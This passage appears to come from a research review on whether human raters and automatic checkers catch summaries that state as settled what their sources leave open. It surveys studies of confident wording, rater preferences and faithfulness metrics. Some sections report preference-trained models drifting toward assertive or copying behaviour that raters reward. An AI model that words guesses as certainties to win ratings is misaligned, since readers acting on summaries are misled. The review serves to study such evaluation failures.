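Ratings of assertiveness correlated with ratings of quality at 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity and quality. Hosking and colleagues worried that training a model on such scores would make it more assertive as a side effect, and they tentatively compared two models. At a given level of quality, Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat was more assertive than the other models, and Cohere's Command 52B was the least assertive. Meta had trained Llama 2 with a reward model, while Cohere had fine-tuned Command directly on preference scores.

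The two models also differ in size, data and maker, and both learned from human preferences in some form, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere. Llama 2 was also not always assertive. With no hidden instruction, it answered a question about making sloe gin by warning that this might be illegal and pointing to products on the market.

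### Why people believe confident advisers

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, showed college students two fictional financial advisers' estimates of the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser's probabilities were reasonably accurate and the other's were too extreme. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They also thought this adviser knew more and, in the experiment that tested it, had been right more often. Price and Stone use the term "confidence heuristic" for this tendency to take confidence as a sign of knowledge and accuracy.

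The heuristic is sensible when confident people do know more. It also depends on how easily people can check what they are told. In an experiment in *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), 377 people, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from photographs, received an adviser's estimate, and could then revise their guess. The confident advisers claimed to be about 95% sure and the others about 30% sure, and either kind could be right or wrong.

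When participants got no information about the adviser's accuracy, they moved 93% of the way toward a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way toward an unconfident one's. When they learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, the adviser's confidence did not significantly affect how far they moved, and they rated confident advisers who kept getting it wrong as the least credible.

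A third group, the one most like raters, could buy this feedback for one of the lottery tickets they were earning. Confidence discouraged them from checking, with 35% of those with a confident adviser ever buying feedback, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. The confident adviser was about twice as persuasive among people who never bought feedback and no more persuasive among those who did, although people who choose to check may differ in other ways from those who don't. The result links the first and third premises, because confident wording may hide errors partly by making a check seem unnecessary.

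Unlike these students, raters have the source on the screen. But reading it takes time, so raters paid by the pair earn less per hour if they are thorough.

People judge language models in much the same way. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked participants how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Answers that opened with "I am sure" got higher estimates than those that opened with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Longer explanations also raised the estimates but didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, participants would have rated the right one higher about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none; guessing would give 50%.

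When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording, hedged or confident, matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So trusting confident wording can be reasonable, but it misleads people when a model words its guesses as confidently as what it read.

### Objections

The correlation of 0.68 does not show that assertiveness raised the quality scores, since good answers may strike people as assertive. The form made this more likely by combining assertiveness with persuasiveness, which overlaps heavily with quality, in a single question: "How assertive and persuasive is the response?"

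The hidden instructions are better evidence about the direction of causation, because the researchers decided which outputs got them. The assertive instruction raised quality scores slightly, and the cautious instruction produced the lowest scores. But the instructions changed more than the tone. When Command 52B was given the cautious instruction and asked how to make sloe gin, it wrote that it didn't know much about that and described how to make ordinary gin. Raters would have good reason to mark that answer down even if the model had worded it confidently.

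A second objection is that the "experts" behind the true error rates were the researchers themselves. They had a hypothesis to test and could often have guessed from an output's tone which instruction produced it. They acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. The samples are also small. The 300 outputs are spread over five settings, so each rate is based on at most 60 outputs, and the rise in inconsistency from 15.2% to 19.3% amounts to about two more errors.

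The number of errors the crowd marked doesn't depend on those labels, though, and it fell by more than two-thirds between the cautious instruction and the assertive one. If the crowd was equally good at spotting errors under both instructions, the assertive outputs must have had less than a third as many errors, and the researchers must have mistaken a large drop for a small rise. It is more likely that the crowd overlooked errors in assertive text, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

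A more serious problem for the argument is that an assertive tone is not the same as an unsupported reading. "Dana postponed the launch because the tests failed" contains no "clearly" or "undoubtedly", and it would settle the same open points even in a timid tone. The two are still connected, because *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that readers take a plain statement as a confident one. A summary that leaves out the word *might* therefore sounds more confident, even with no added emphasis.

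Plain statements can also persuade better than emphatic ones. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 people judge claims before and after reading an AI's response. The responses that changed beliefs most were detailed and used neither hedges nor phrases like "I am confident". Emphatic responses also moved people toward the AI's view, but were less likely to make them switch sides. The launch summary has the same plain tone, but lacks the extra facts, statistics and citations that counted as detail. In the fact-checking half of the experiment, the AI was always right, so persuading people did no harm.

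Other research suggests that people judge advisers who say they are unsure more harshly than advisers who give uncertain advice. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range or a probability, or who said that one outcome was more likely than another. When asked to choose between advisers, they more often picked the one who gave uncertain advice. In all but one of Gaertig and Simmons's 2023 studies, people were at least as inclined to follow a forecast with a confidence interval as one without.

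A faithful summary resembles the kind of advice these people accepted. In "Dana said the launch may have to wait", the uncertainty is Dana's, and the summarizer is definite about what Dana said. Hosking and colleagues' cautious instruction instead produced text in which the writer seems unsure. Raters could dislike such text and still not mind a hedge that comes from the source.

Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports one exception in the 2018 studies, in which participants disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably". Raters' reactions may therefore depend largely on how a summary words its uncertainty. "Dana probably postponed the launch" sounds as if the writer lost confidence mid-sentence, and raters might like it less than "Dana said the launch may have to wait", even though the second leaves more open.

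## The case that raters prefer the faithful version once they see the difference

On the rival view, a rater who checks the launch source and finds no failed test will mark down "Dana postponed the launch because the tests failed". On this view, raters don't want invented certainty and choose it only when they fail to notice it.

This view is compatible with much of the argument that raters reward confident readings, since that argument mostly concerns raters who don't check. The two views disagree about raters who do. If checking changes their choices, a developer can get better ratings by making the difference between two summaries easy to see, but this won't change much if raters still prefer the settled version after seeing the difference.

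Subbiah and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they asked people to choose between two versions of the same sentence, one edited to stay closer to the source.

### Rewriting contested claims

The title *Is the Top Still Spinning?* refers to the film *Inception*, which ends before the audience can see whether a spinning top falls. A summary that says the top is about to fall would settle something the film leaves open. The paper's experiments used StorySumm, a collection of 32 stories from amateur writing forums on Reddit. Three GPT or Claude models had summarized each story, and several annotators had already labeled the 568 summary sentences for faithfulness.

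Two of the researchers read through the annotators' disagreements and sorted the causes into four types: "wording", "detail", "causation" and "explicit". A practice story from one of their prompts illustrates the first three. Shelly's dog almost eats an injured squirrel, and she carries the squirrel home and gets advice from a vet. The wording of "The dog's prey drive is activated" overlaps with what happened but doesn't quite match it. "Little fluffy squirrel" adds an assumed detail. "She figures out how to nurse it back to health" leaves out the vet's part in the causation.

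One example of the explicit type is a summary of an apparent abduction that changed the story's "strange figures" to aliens. Many readers accepted this as the obvious interpretation, but others objected that the story never identifies the figures.

To confirm that these features cause disagreement, Subbiah and colleagues had Claude 3.5 add them to some claims and remove them from others. Three annotators agreed on the faithfulness of 27% of the claims written to be contestable and 56% of those written to be clear. Even 56% is low for claims meant to be clear, and the researchers attributed much of the remaining disagreement to annotator error.

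In the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a story, its summary and one sentence from the summary, with instructions to rewrite anything subjective with as few edits as possible and to repeat the sentence if nothing needed fixing. In the abduction example, the rewrite used the story's own description of the figures.

The researchers also use this procedure as an automatic measure, the Ambiguity Rewrite Metric. It counts a sentence as ambiguous whenever the rewrite differs from the original. The number of changed words and the number of separate reasons the model gives for its changes show how serious the ambiguity is.

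The metric is only a moderately good detector. Its best balanced accuracy against the researchers' own labels was 69% with Claude and 64% with GPT-4, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking Claude whether a sentence was objective, with a few worked examples, reached 66% and had a higher F1 score than the metric (0.62 against 0.53). The rewrites matter more than the metric for the question about raters, because they give people a second version of each sentence to compare with the first.

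Three freelancers, recruited through Upwork and screened with a pilot task, judged each sentence. They saw the story and a summary containing either the original sentence or the rewrite, chosen at random, and said whether that sentence was faithful. They then saw the other version and picked the better one.

| | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of three raters judged it faithful | 20% | 89% |
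| All three raters gave the same verdict | 36% | 57% |
| Raters preferred it | 23% | 77% |

The paper doesn't report the number of sentences. The smallest number that fits all the percentages is 91, with 44 shown first as originals and 47 as rewrites. If so, raters preferred the rewrite for 70 of the 91, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 84%. This interval assumes the sentences are independent, which is not quite true because they come from a small set of stories. Even so, the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

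When raters preferred a rewrite, they also judged the model's reasons for its edits. By majority vote, they called 69% of the reasons important to their choice and fewer than 1% wrong. They rejected deliberately nonsensical explanations in five of six judgments, so they weren't accepting just anything. However, they could mark a reason only as important, neutral or wrong, so they couldn't report that a rewrite simply read better. For about a quarter of the explanations, no reason was rated important by a majority.

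The 23% figure can also replace the invented 20% in the earlier formula for the chance that a rater who notices the problem still chooses the settled summary. This barely changes the result. The settled summary wins most comparisons only if fewer than about one in six raters notice the problem. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, crowd raters detected inconsistency that rarely only under the assertive instruction.

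### How far the result reaches

Unlike ordinary raters, these raters had the story in front of them, knew which sentence to look at, and had to decide whether it was faithful before choosing a favorite. Hosking and colleagues confirmed that looking for errors changes how people judge quality. The raters may also have felt some pressure to be consistent, since preferring a sentence they had just called unfaithful would look odd.

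So the 77% describes people who have just checked. The rival view is about those people, but the figure doesn't show how often raters would choose the faithful version without help. To find out, researchers could give the same pairs to a second group and ask only which sentence is better.

The order in which the two versions appeared is less of a worry. Raters chose the version they had seen in the summary 57% of the time, which was not a significant bias. Originals and rewrites appeared in the summary about equally often, so any such bias should mostly cancel out.

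Another difficulty is that the rewrites corrected plain mistakes as well as contestable readings, and it would be unsurprising if raters preferred a version that corrected an obvious mistake. Most of the StorySumm sentences with an "unfaithful" label also had a "subjective" one, and fewer than a quarter of the originals in this test passed as faithful.

But all three raters should agree on an obvious mistake, and they split on nearly two-thirds of the originals. This suggests that most of these sentences were contestable, although a careless rater can also split a vote.

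Raters preferred 23% of the original sentences and judged a similar share, 20%, faithful. Perhaps they preferred an original only when they found nothing wrong with it, in which case the experiment supports the rival view more strongly than the 77% suggests. Subbiah and colleagues don't report whether the preferred originals were the ones judged faithful.

The results also don't break the preferences down by type, which is the most serious gap. The clearest type of unsupported reading, an explicit reading of something the author left open, was the rarest in the collection. Suppose it made up about nine of the 91 sentences. Raters preferred the original for 21 sentences overall, and those could include all nine without changing the rewrites' 77% win rate.

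The researchers write that some people like the interpretive jump, and that explicit readings may be acceptable in a summary meant to interpret a story as well as condense it. They consider the other three types always undesirable. Someone who thinks the story is plainly about aliens might well find "strange figures" needlessly vague.

Raters should be receptive to confident readings of fiction, because a wrong guess about an amateur short story does little harm and a helpful one makes the plot easier to follow. If they prefer the careful version even here, they may prefer it more strongly when errors have consequences. This would hold best for sentences that assume a small detail, since those also settle points the source leaves open, but it remains a guess for explicit readings.

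### Raters who liked copied sentences

In an early OpenAI experiment, raters favored text taken straight from the source, more strongly than the researchers wanted. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Paid raters saw four summaries at a time and picked the best. The researchers trained a reward model on about 60,000 of these judgments, then used it to train the summarizer.

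The summarizer learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and did so 98% of the time for news and 71% of the time for Reddit posts. It copied somewhat selectively, and almost never started from the opening words of a Reddit post that began with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello".

A summarizer that copies "Dana said the launch might have to wait after the test results" preserves the uncertainty about the delay. It can still mislead by leaving out a later sentence that changes the meaning, but it can't add a failed test that the source never mentions. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying model made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. Before any fine-tuning, the same model did so in 6 of 30 on each, so training on raters' choices made summaries much more faithful here.

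The most useful comparison is with a model that first imitated human-written summaries and then went through the same preference training. It paraphrased more than the copying model and was accurate in only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of 30 news summaries. Labelers preferred the copying model on 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles. Training penalized both models for summaries outside the same length range, so length probably explains little of the preference.

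One of two explanations Ziegler and colleagues offer is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy but didn't mention copying. The untrained model sometimes copied, its copied sentences were accurate, and the reward made it copy more. The paper says the model "degenerated to copying" but at least doesn't make false statements. This fits the rival view well, though the labelers were explicitly told to penalize inaccuracy.

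As the researchers point out, though, it doesn't explain why labelers preferred the copying model's summaries to ones written by people on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Labelers preferred the first three sentences of the text to the human summaries by even wider margins. Length could be part of the reason. In one example about a solar-powered plane, the human summary has 27 words and the copying model's has 50. The crowd workers in *Revisiting the Gold Standard* gave longer summaries higher scores.

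The other explanation is that labelers were looking for copying itself. A labeler who mainly checks for copied text can get through many comparisons quickly. The researchers think they missed this behavior because labels arrived continuously during training, which made quality control harder. The labelers were applying a somewhat different standard from the researchers'. When choosing among four summaries of a Reddit post, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with the labelers 46% of the time (chance would be 25%).

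If that explanation is right, the experiment supports the rival view less than it first seems to, because hurried labelers rewarded summaries they could check easily, and those happened to be faithful. The argument for confident readings also assumes that checking takes effort, but it implies that hurried raters will go by how clear a summary sounds. Which shortcut they take may depend on the summaries they are comparing. A rater can look for matching words when one summary repeats the source and another paraphrases it, but when every summary is a paraphrase, as with the two versions of the launch summary, the rater has to compare their meaning.

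### Whether people dislike uncertain advice as such

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* found that people mostly don't dislike uncertainty when they know it is honest. If they did, it would be harder to defend the view that raters prefer the faithful summary once they see the difference. Participants predicted basketball and baseball results and earned more for correct predictions. Their advice came from betting markets, so it was good whether or not it sounded certain.

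According to results quoted in the blog post *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), participants rated "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win the game" more highly than a flat prediction that the Cubs would win. Participants also chose between an adviser who gave approximate odds and one who gave a certain prediction. When the second adviser gave the odds, 82.4% chose that adviser, compared with only 16.2% when the second adviser gave the certain prediction. About five in six therefore chose the adviser who gave odds in either case.

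In a larger follow-up, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) measured what people did with the advice. Across 12 studies, 17,615 participants forecast sports results, COVID-19 deaths or other people's survey answers. They made their own forecast and then saw a best guess from a statistical model or a human adviser. Some also saw a confidence interval around it. The best guess was the same with or without the interval, so only the stated uncertainty differed. In most of the studies, participants then chose which forecast to submit for a bonus.

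People rarely minded when an adviser gave an interval, whether or not they knew how well the adviser had done before. In the weight-guessing experiment by Sah and colleagues, confident advisers lost their advantage once people learned who had been right, but people don't always need a track record to accept an honest statement of uncertainty.

The uncertain adviser probably has an advantage in sports forecasting that a summarizer lacks. Everyone knows that nobody can be sure who will win a baseball game, so a flat prediction may sound naive. The blog post similarly suggests that claims of complete certainty may lack credibility. But a reader has no such reason to doubt "Dana postponed the launch," because it describes a past event that a summarizer could easily know about.

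Uncertain advice can also contain more information than certain advice. A 57% chance shows a bettor how close the game is, but "might have to wait" gives a reader less information than "postponed". *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* also reports that the preference for uncertain advice was stronger when the stated probability was higher. Many hedges in ordinary sources are closer to the disliked "probably" than to a percentage, and some indicate no particular probability.

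Finally, the participants could lose money by trusting false certainty. This makes them more like the manager who has to decide whether to call Dana than like a rater, who is paid the same whether or not the launch goes ahead. Readers who have to act on a summary might want the hedge even if raters don't.

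## Whether raters and automatic metrics notice an unsupported reading

By the rough formula used so far, the settled summary wins most comparisons only if fewer than about one in six raters notice the unsupported reading. Researchers have measured how often people catch errors in summaries and have also tested software, which developers increasingly use in place of human checkers.

### What careful readers miss

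The stories in the rewriting experiment came from *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of how many errors people find. The researchers first asked two groups of four paid workers whether each of 96 summaries was consistent with its story. One group came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and the other was made up of freelancers from Upwork. A summary passed if at least three of the four workers in a group approved it. The Mechanical Turk group passed 97% of the summaries and the Upwork group passed 64%. When the researchers did the task themselves, they passed 45%.

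These are group verdicts, but they allow a rough estimate for individuals. The researchers eventually found errors in 60 of the 96 summaries, while the Mechanical Turk group failed only about three. If each worker had the same independent chance *d* of noticing an error, the chance that at least two of four would notice it is

1 − (1 − *d*)⁴ − 4*d*(1 − *d*)³.

Setting this to 3/60 gives a *d* of about 10%. The Upwork freelancers failed about 35 summaries, which gives a *d* of about 43%. With these values in the earlier formula, the settled summary would win about 52% of comparisons among the Mechanical Turk workers and 41% among the freelancers. The exact percentages mean little, because the formula contains an invented number and some errors are much harder to spot than others. But a developer's choice of workforce could plausibly decide which version wins. All these workers had instructions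 to look for inconsistencies, unlike Hosking and colleagues' quality raters.

Subbiah and colleagues dropped Mechanical Turk and compared three more careful methods. In the first, three freelancers judged every sentence and explained each error they marked. In the second, three of the researchers judged whole summaries and argued about them until they agreed, which took about ten hours. All three had initially agreed on only 46% of the summaries. In the third, a hybrid method, GPT-4 suggested possible inconsistencies, and three new freelancers considered each one before giving a verdict.

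| Method | Unfaithful summaries found, out of 60 | Found by this method alone |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 2 |
| Researchers, after discussion | 43 | 4 |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 6 |

The freelancers who judged sentences missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries, even though they agreed almost perfectly, with a score of 0.85. Most studies would have taken their labels as the truth. The true number of unfaithful summaries may be higher than 60, because the researchers counted only those that at least one of the three methods found.

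One error that only the hybrid method caught closely resembles the invented test failure. In the story, members of a rescue team look at each other just as a radio comes to life. According to the summary, the team "was about to leave", but nothing in the story supports this. A reader can easily believe they read it there, since a rescue team at the end of a search might well be leaving.

The hybrid method also wrongly failed 15 summaries. In one case, GPT-4 suggested that a character was not the victim of a curse because it had been aimed at her father. The freelancers accepted this, although the character says outright that the curse had condemned her to her present life. Apparently, people who miss errors on their own can also be persuaded that a correct summary contains one.

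Errors may be getting harder to find. Subbiah and colleagues called an error easy if all three freelancers marked it and hard if one of them missed it. Of the unfaithful summaries, 6 of the 15 from older models were hard, compared with 15 of the 20 from newer ones. The easy errors tended to concern main events in the story, while the hard ones tended to concern small details or slight changes of meaning. Leaving out a "might" would be a hard error.

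### One label for a whole summary

A rater can notice an unsupported reading and still approve the summary. Researchers usually call a summary unfaithful if even one sentence lacks support, but most datasets of human judgments have only one label per summary. *Averaging Bias* tests whether raters who give these labels apply that strict rule or approve a summary that is mostly right.

The researchers had five open-weight language models score every sentence in four collections of summaries, then checked whether the human labels correlated better with each summary's lowest sentence score (the strict rule) or with its average. Suppose a summary has four sentences, and only "Dana postponed the launch because the tests failed" is unsupported. If supported sentences score 1 and unsupported ones score 0, the summary gets 0 under the strict rule and 0.75 under the average.

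In two of the four collections, the average was the better match for all five models. With the largest model, Qwen3-32B, the correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.47 in one and from 0.19 to 0.24 in the other. In the remaining two collections, the average was the better match for only three models.

The pattern might instead arise because the models sometimes flag a good sentence by mistake. One false alarm makes the lowest score 0 but barely changes the average. The researchers checked 492 sentences by hand and found that the models' error rates, which reached 29% in one case, were too low to produce the pattern.

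They also looked for summaries that people had labeled faithful but in which all five models objected to a sentence. These made up between 2% and 40% of the summaries labeled faithful, depending on the collection. A person reviewed a sample and found that 61 of its 78 flagged sentences were unsupported. Some contained only website boilerplate that had leaked into the summary, but others overstated the source or distorted an event.

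If people choosing between two summaries also average over sentences, an unsupported reading counts against a summary less when more good sentences surround it. The study didn't test comparisons, and its longest summaries, with more than eight sentences on average, were in one of the collections with a weak pattern. The researchers' simulation suggests that the test could easily miss averaging in that collection. The two correlations would be equal even if 40% of the labels came from averaging.

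### When readers disagree about what follows

So far, we have assumed that raters who accept an unsupported reading either missed it or forgave it. But some may have read the source carefully and decided that the reading follows from it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), asked whether disagreements about what follows from a text are just noise that disappears with more ratings.

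The researchers showed each of 500 sentence pairs, drawn from five collections, to 50 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers assumed the first sentence was true and used a slider to rate the second from definitely false to definitely true. After removing unreliable workers and a few unusable pairs, the researchers had an average of 39 ratings per pair. For each pair, they set ten ratings aside and described the rest in two ways, with a single bell curve and with a mixture of several. If people share one answer but express it imprecisely, the single curve should predict the ten ratings set aside as well as the mixture does.

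Most pairs had no substantial second group of raters, but about 20% did, and allowing for that group generally improved predictions of new ratings. Random carelessness would spread the ratings out and wouldn't create a second cluster that reappears in new ratings. Raters disagreed on one pair about whether swatting something has to be forceful, and on another about whether what someone "confesses" must be true.

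In a follow-up, workers disagreed more when they saw more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 with single words to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with a paragraph. Fatigue from judging longer texts could explain part of the rise, but the signs of two separate groups were also stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with single words. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suspect that context gives people more material for inferences about what a speaker meant, and that people draw those inferences differently.

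"The results were bad" is probably this kind of inference. Some readers of the launch source would accept it and others wouldn't, and a majority vote would hide that disagreement. This also complicates the view that raters choose the faithful version once they see the difference. Pointing out that Dana never mentions a failure will change the mind of a rater who overlooked this, but not of a rater who thinks Dana obviously meant a failure.

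### How the automatic methods work

Automatic metrics fall into four overlapping families. The launch example shows what each would have to detect, although the scores below are invented.

Entailment scoring uses a trained classifier to label how a statement in the summary relates to evidence from the source. A three-way classifier divides its confidence among "entailed", "contradicted" and "neutral", which means the source neither establishes the statement nor rules it out. For "Dana postponed the launch because the tests failed", it might give 35% to entailed, 60% to neutral and 5% to contradicted. A metric that checks only for contradictions would pass the summary. A metric that reports only the entailed score would give 35% whether the rest was neutral or contradicted.

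*Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) uses a three-way classifier for this reason when looking for conflicts between news reports. It also splits each summary sentence into single facts and requires every one to pass, because a check on the whole sentence can miss one unsupported clause. The launch sentence contains at least three facts, none of which should pass: Dana postponed the launch, the tests failed, and the failure caused the postponement.

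When there are several sources, a summary can get a perfect entailment score and still settle a point they leave open. If one report says 30 people died and another says 47, a summary that gives either number is fully supported by one of them. Guan found that a language model asked to summarize several reports mentioned only 18% of the conflicts between them and typically gave a single value as if the reports agreed. A system that searched for contradictions before writing mentioned 61%.

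Question-based metrics generate questions about the summary, answer them once from the summary and once from the source, and compare the answers. FEQA, the study with the Lamar Odom example, takes this approach. It can fail on the launch summary because a question can contain the unsupported reading. For "What did Dana postpone?", the software would answer "the launch" from the summary and could easily answer the same from the source, since nothing else there could be postponed. For "Why did Dana postpone it?", it would answer "the tests failed" from the summary and perhaps "the test results" from the source, and those answers share a word. Only a question like "How did the tests go?" would reveal the unsupported claim, provided the software can reply that the source has no answer. If the metric averages over all three questions, the summary may score quite well.

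Some checkers replace the general classifier with a small model trained specifically to judge support. MiniCheck, for example, is a language model fine-tuned on artificially generated examples. It compares each claim in a summary with passages from the source. Its ability to catch the change from "might have to wait" to "postponed" depends largely on whether its training examples included similar changes.

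Language models can also act as judges. The simplest prompt gives the model the source and summary and asks whether the summary is faithful. Other prompts have the model reason first, check one claim at a time, or fill in a checklist. The wording matters when the source leaves a point open. Koupaee and colleagues tested one basic prompt that defines a summary as consistent if the source "either stated or implied" its content. A model given that prompt could reasonably accept "the test results were bad", because Dana arguably implies it.

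### Thresholds and yes/no answers

Metrics that produce a number need a cutoff. The launch summary's hypothetical entailment score of 35% passes at a cutoff of 30% and fails at 50%. Either way, the label doesn't show that most of the classifier's confidence was in neutral.

Cutoffs also don't transfer well to new summaries. Subbiah and colleagues chose cutoffs for two trained checkers, UniEval and AlignScore, using summaries by older models. At those cutoffs, UniEval's balanced accuracy was 69% on the older models' summaries but 54% on summaries by newer models. AlignScore's fell from 63% to 55%. The two sets also covered different stories, so the change of models may not fully explain the drop.

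The number does not necessarily measure how open a point is, so 50% may not mean that readers would split evenly. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this with BERT, a standard language model in 2019, and found that its confidence matched human disagreement poorly. It was highly confident on some pairs that divided people and much less so on others on which they agreed. Newer models may do better, but a developer would have to check.

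Judges that answer yes or no don't need a cutoff, but they can be very lenient. Only 37.5% of the StorySumm summaries were faithful according to the merged human labels, yet Claude 3 passed 95% of all the summaries and GPT-4 passed 71%. When GPT-4 had to explain its reasoning before answering, it passed 94%. It did better when it judged each claim separately, passing 53% and reaching a balanced accuracy of 65%, the best of any automatic method in the study.

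MiniCheck had the opposite problem and passed only 18% of the summaries. It caught 80% of the unfaithful summaries but also rejected 86% of the faithful ones. If it did no better on news, it would correctly reject the launch summary with the failed tests, but it would probably reject the cautious one too.

Weak human labels can make these methods look better than they are. GPT-4's claim-by-claim method scored 67% against the labels of the freelancers who had judged each sentence, and the researchers scored 69%, so the method looked nearly as accurate as the experts. The method scored 65% against the merged labels, and the researchers scored 86%. The 86% is somewhat inflated because any error the researchers had found counted as real, but the researchers had clearly lost points under the freelancers' labels for noticing errors that the freelancers missed.

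### Adding a third label

Some researchers have given annotators more options than faithful and unfaithful. Koupaee and colleagues, who added the "ambiguous" label for meeting summaries, sorted the causes of ambiguity into 16 types. Two examples in their instructions resemble the launch summary. In one, a security expert describes a hypothetical attack on a power grid, and the summary says the expert warned that people could lose power. In the other, a city is short of parking and plans a new garage, and the summary joins the two facts with "because".

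In the meeting summaries, the most common types were inferences from common sense (30 cases), logical deductions (29) and sentences that merged separate matters (28). Lost context, the type that covers hypotheticals presented as fact, had 14 cases, and a type that includes unstated causes had three.

The agreement score rose to 0.73 after two experts reviewed the labels. Because this score describes the reviewed data, it is not evidence that two new readers would agree as well.

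This label also doesn't quite match the problem of open points. Koupaee and colleagues define a summary as ambiguous when it has several correct interpretations that lead to opposite verdicts. "Dana postponed the launch" has one clear interpretation, and the uncertainty is all in the source. An annotator who followed the definition would probably call the sentence unfaithful, while one who followed the examples might call it ambiguous.

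To detect errors, Koupaee and colleagues set up a debate among four copies of Llama 3, a 2024 model. Two start by arguing that the summary is faithful and two that it isn't, whatever they would have answered on their own. They argue for up to three rounds, and if they still disagree, other copies of the model read the arguments and decide. Two of the debaters would have to look for an error in the launch summary, and the missing "might" is an obvious candidate.

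On the meeting summaries, a single model asked directly had a balanced accuracy of 68%. One debate raised this to 75%, and combining three separate debates raised it to 78%. Much of the improvement came from assigning positions, since a debate without them scored only 69%. The debates also produced more false alarms, which the researchers attribute partly to ambiguous sentences and petty objections about missing detail.

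The arguments also helped in finding ambiguous sentences. A model that read the debate and the list of ambiguity types reached a balanced accuracy of 71%. Asking one model the same question 41 times and looking for a near-even split reached 52%, barely better than guessing. That low score is discouraging for checks like the one Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe, which rely on a model changing its answer when a point is open.

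*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses two intermediate labels. "Questionable" covers content that some people would call a hallucination and others wouldn't. "Benign" covers clear additions that a reader would accept because common sense, logic or general knowledge supports them. Any other unsupported content is "unwanted". "The tests failed" is probably unwanted, "the results were bad" might be questionable, and "Johnny, their son" could reasonably be called benign.

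Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination, labeled 750 summaries by ten models. When only the "consistent" and "unwanted" labels counted, their agreement was 0.749. Adding "benign" as a separate category lowered it to 0.679. Adding "questionable", with "benign" counted as "consistent", lowered it to 0.582. These figures reflect agreement after the annotators had discussed their differences. Before that, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

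How strictly a developer treats the intermediate labels can change which model looks best. When only unwanted content counted against a model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third, with 48% of its summaries affected. When questionable and benign content also counted, the model dropped to seventh, with 83% affected. Readers would accept many of its additions.

Automatic detectors did badly on these summaries. The best method, which had GPT-4o check smaller pieces of each summary, reached a balanced accuracy of 62%. GPT-4o scored 56% when simply asked about the whole summary and 52% when asked to reason step by step. Bao and colleagues broke down the mistakes of 13 detectors, and for nine of them, more than 70% of the mistakes came from labeling unwanted content as consistent.

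But the researchers had chosen summaries on which popular detectors, including GPT-4o, disagreed. That almost guaranteed low scores, which don't show how these methods would do on ordinary summaries. For scoring, the researchers also merged the labels back into two, counting "questionable" as unfaithful and "benign" as faithful, so a detector got no credit for identifying a case as debatable.

### Asking about certainty directly

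A judge can also check specifically for lost hedges. The checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* has 30 questions for summaries, in five groups of six. One group covers certainty, and other questions check whether the summary adds a cause the source doesn't support or reports something planned or speculative as having happened. Together, these questions cover almost everything wrong with the launch summary.

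The judge model answers each question with a score from 1 to 10. The method averages the scores within each group, and a small neural network trained on English examples turns the five averages into a single yes or no. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, this method reached 75% balanced accuracy on news summaries in eight other languages, compared with 70% for asking for a verdict directly. The results ranged from 65% in Amharic to 85.5% in Spanish.

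The checklist helped much less with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which averaged 74.5% on the same summaries without it and 74.8% with it. A stronger judge may already check most of what the list covers. The researchers don't report how well either model answered the certainty questions, so the gain for Qwen could have come from any part of the list.

Averaging within groups can also hide a single problem. Suppose a summary reads "Dana said the launch might have to wait because of the test results." It keeps the hedge but states a cause where the source gives only a sequence. If the judge scores the question covering this error 1, the worst score, and the other five in its group 10, the best, the group still averages 8.5. *Averaging Bias* found much the same tendency in people.

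The best scores in these studies are well above chance but leave many errors undetected:

| Study | What the judge checked | Best automatic method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subbiah and colleagues | Story summaries | GPT-4, one claim at a time | 65% |
| Bao and colleagues | Summaries chosen to be hard | GPT-4o, on smaller pieces | 62% |
| Koupaee and colleagues | Meeting summaries | Three Llama 3 debates | 78% |
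| *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer* | News summaries in eight languages | Qwen3-235B with a checklist | 75% |
| *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer* | Answers based on retrieved passages, in four languages | Qwen3-235B with a checklist | 82% |

The rows are not a ranking, because the texts differ in difficulty and the human labels differ in quality. None of the judges is among the strongest models of late 2026, and those models may well do better. Zhou and colleagues' checking model had already reached 87% on single facts from conversations.

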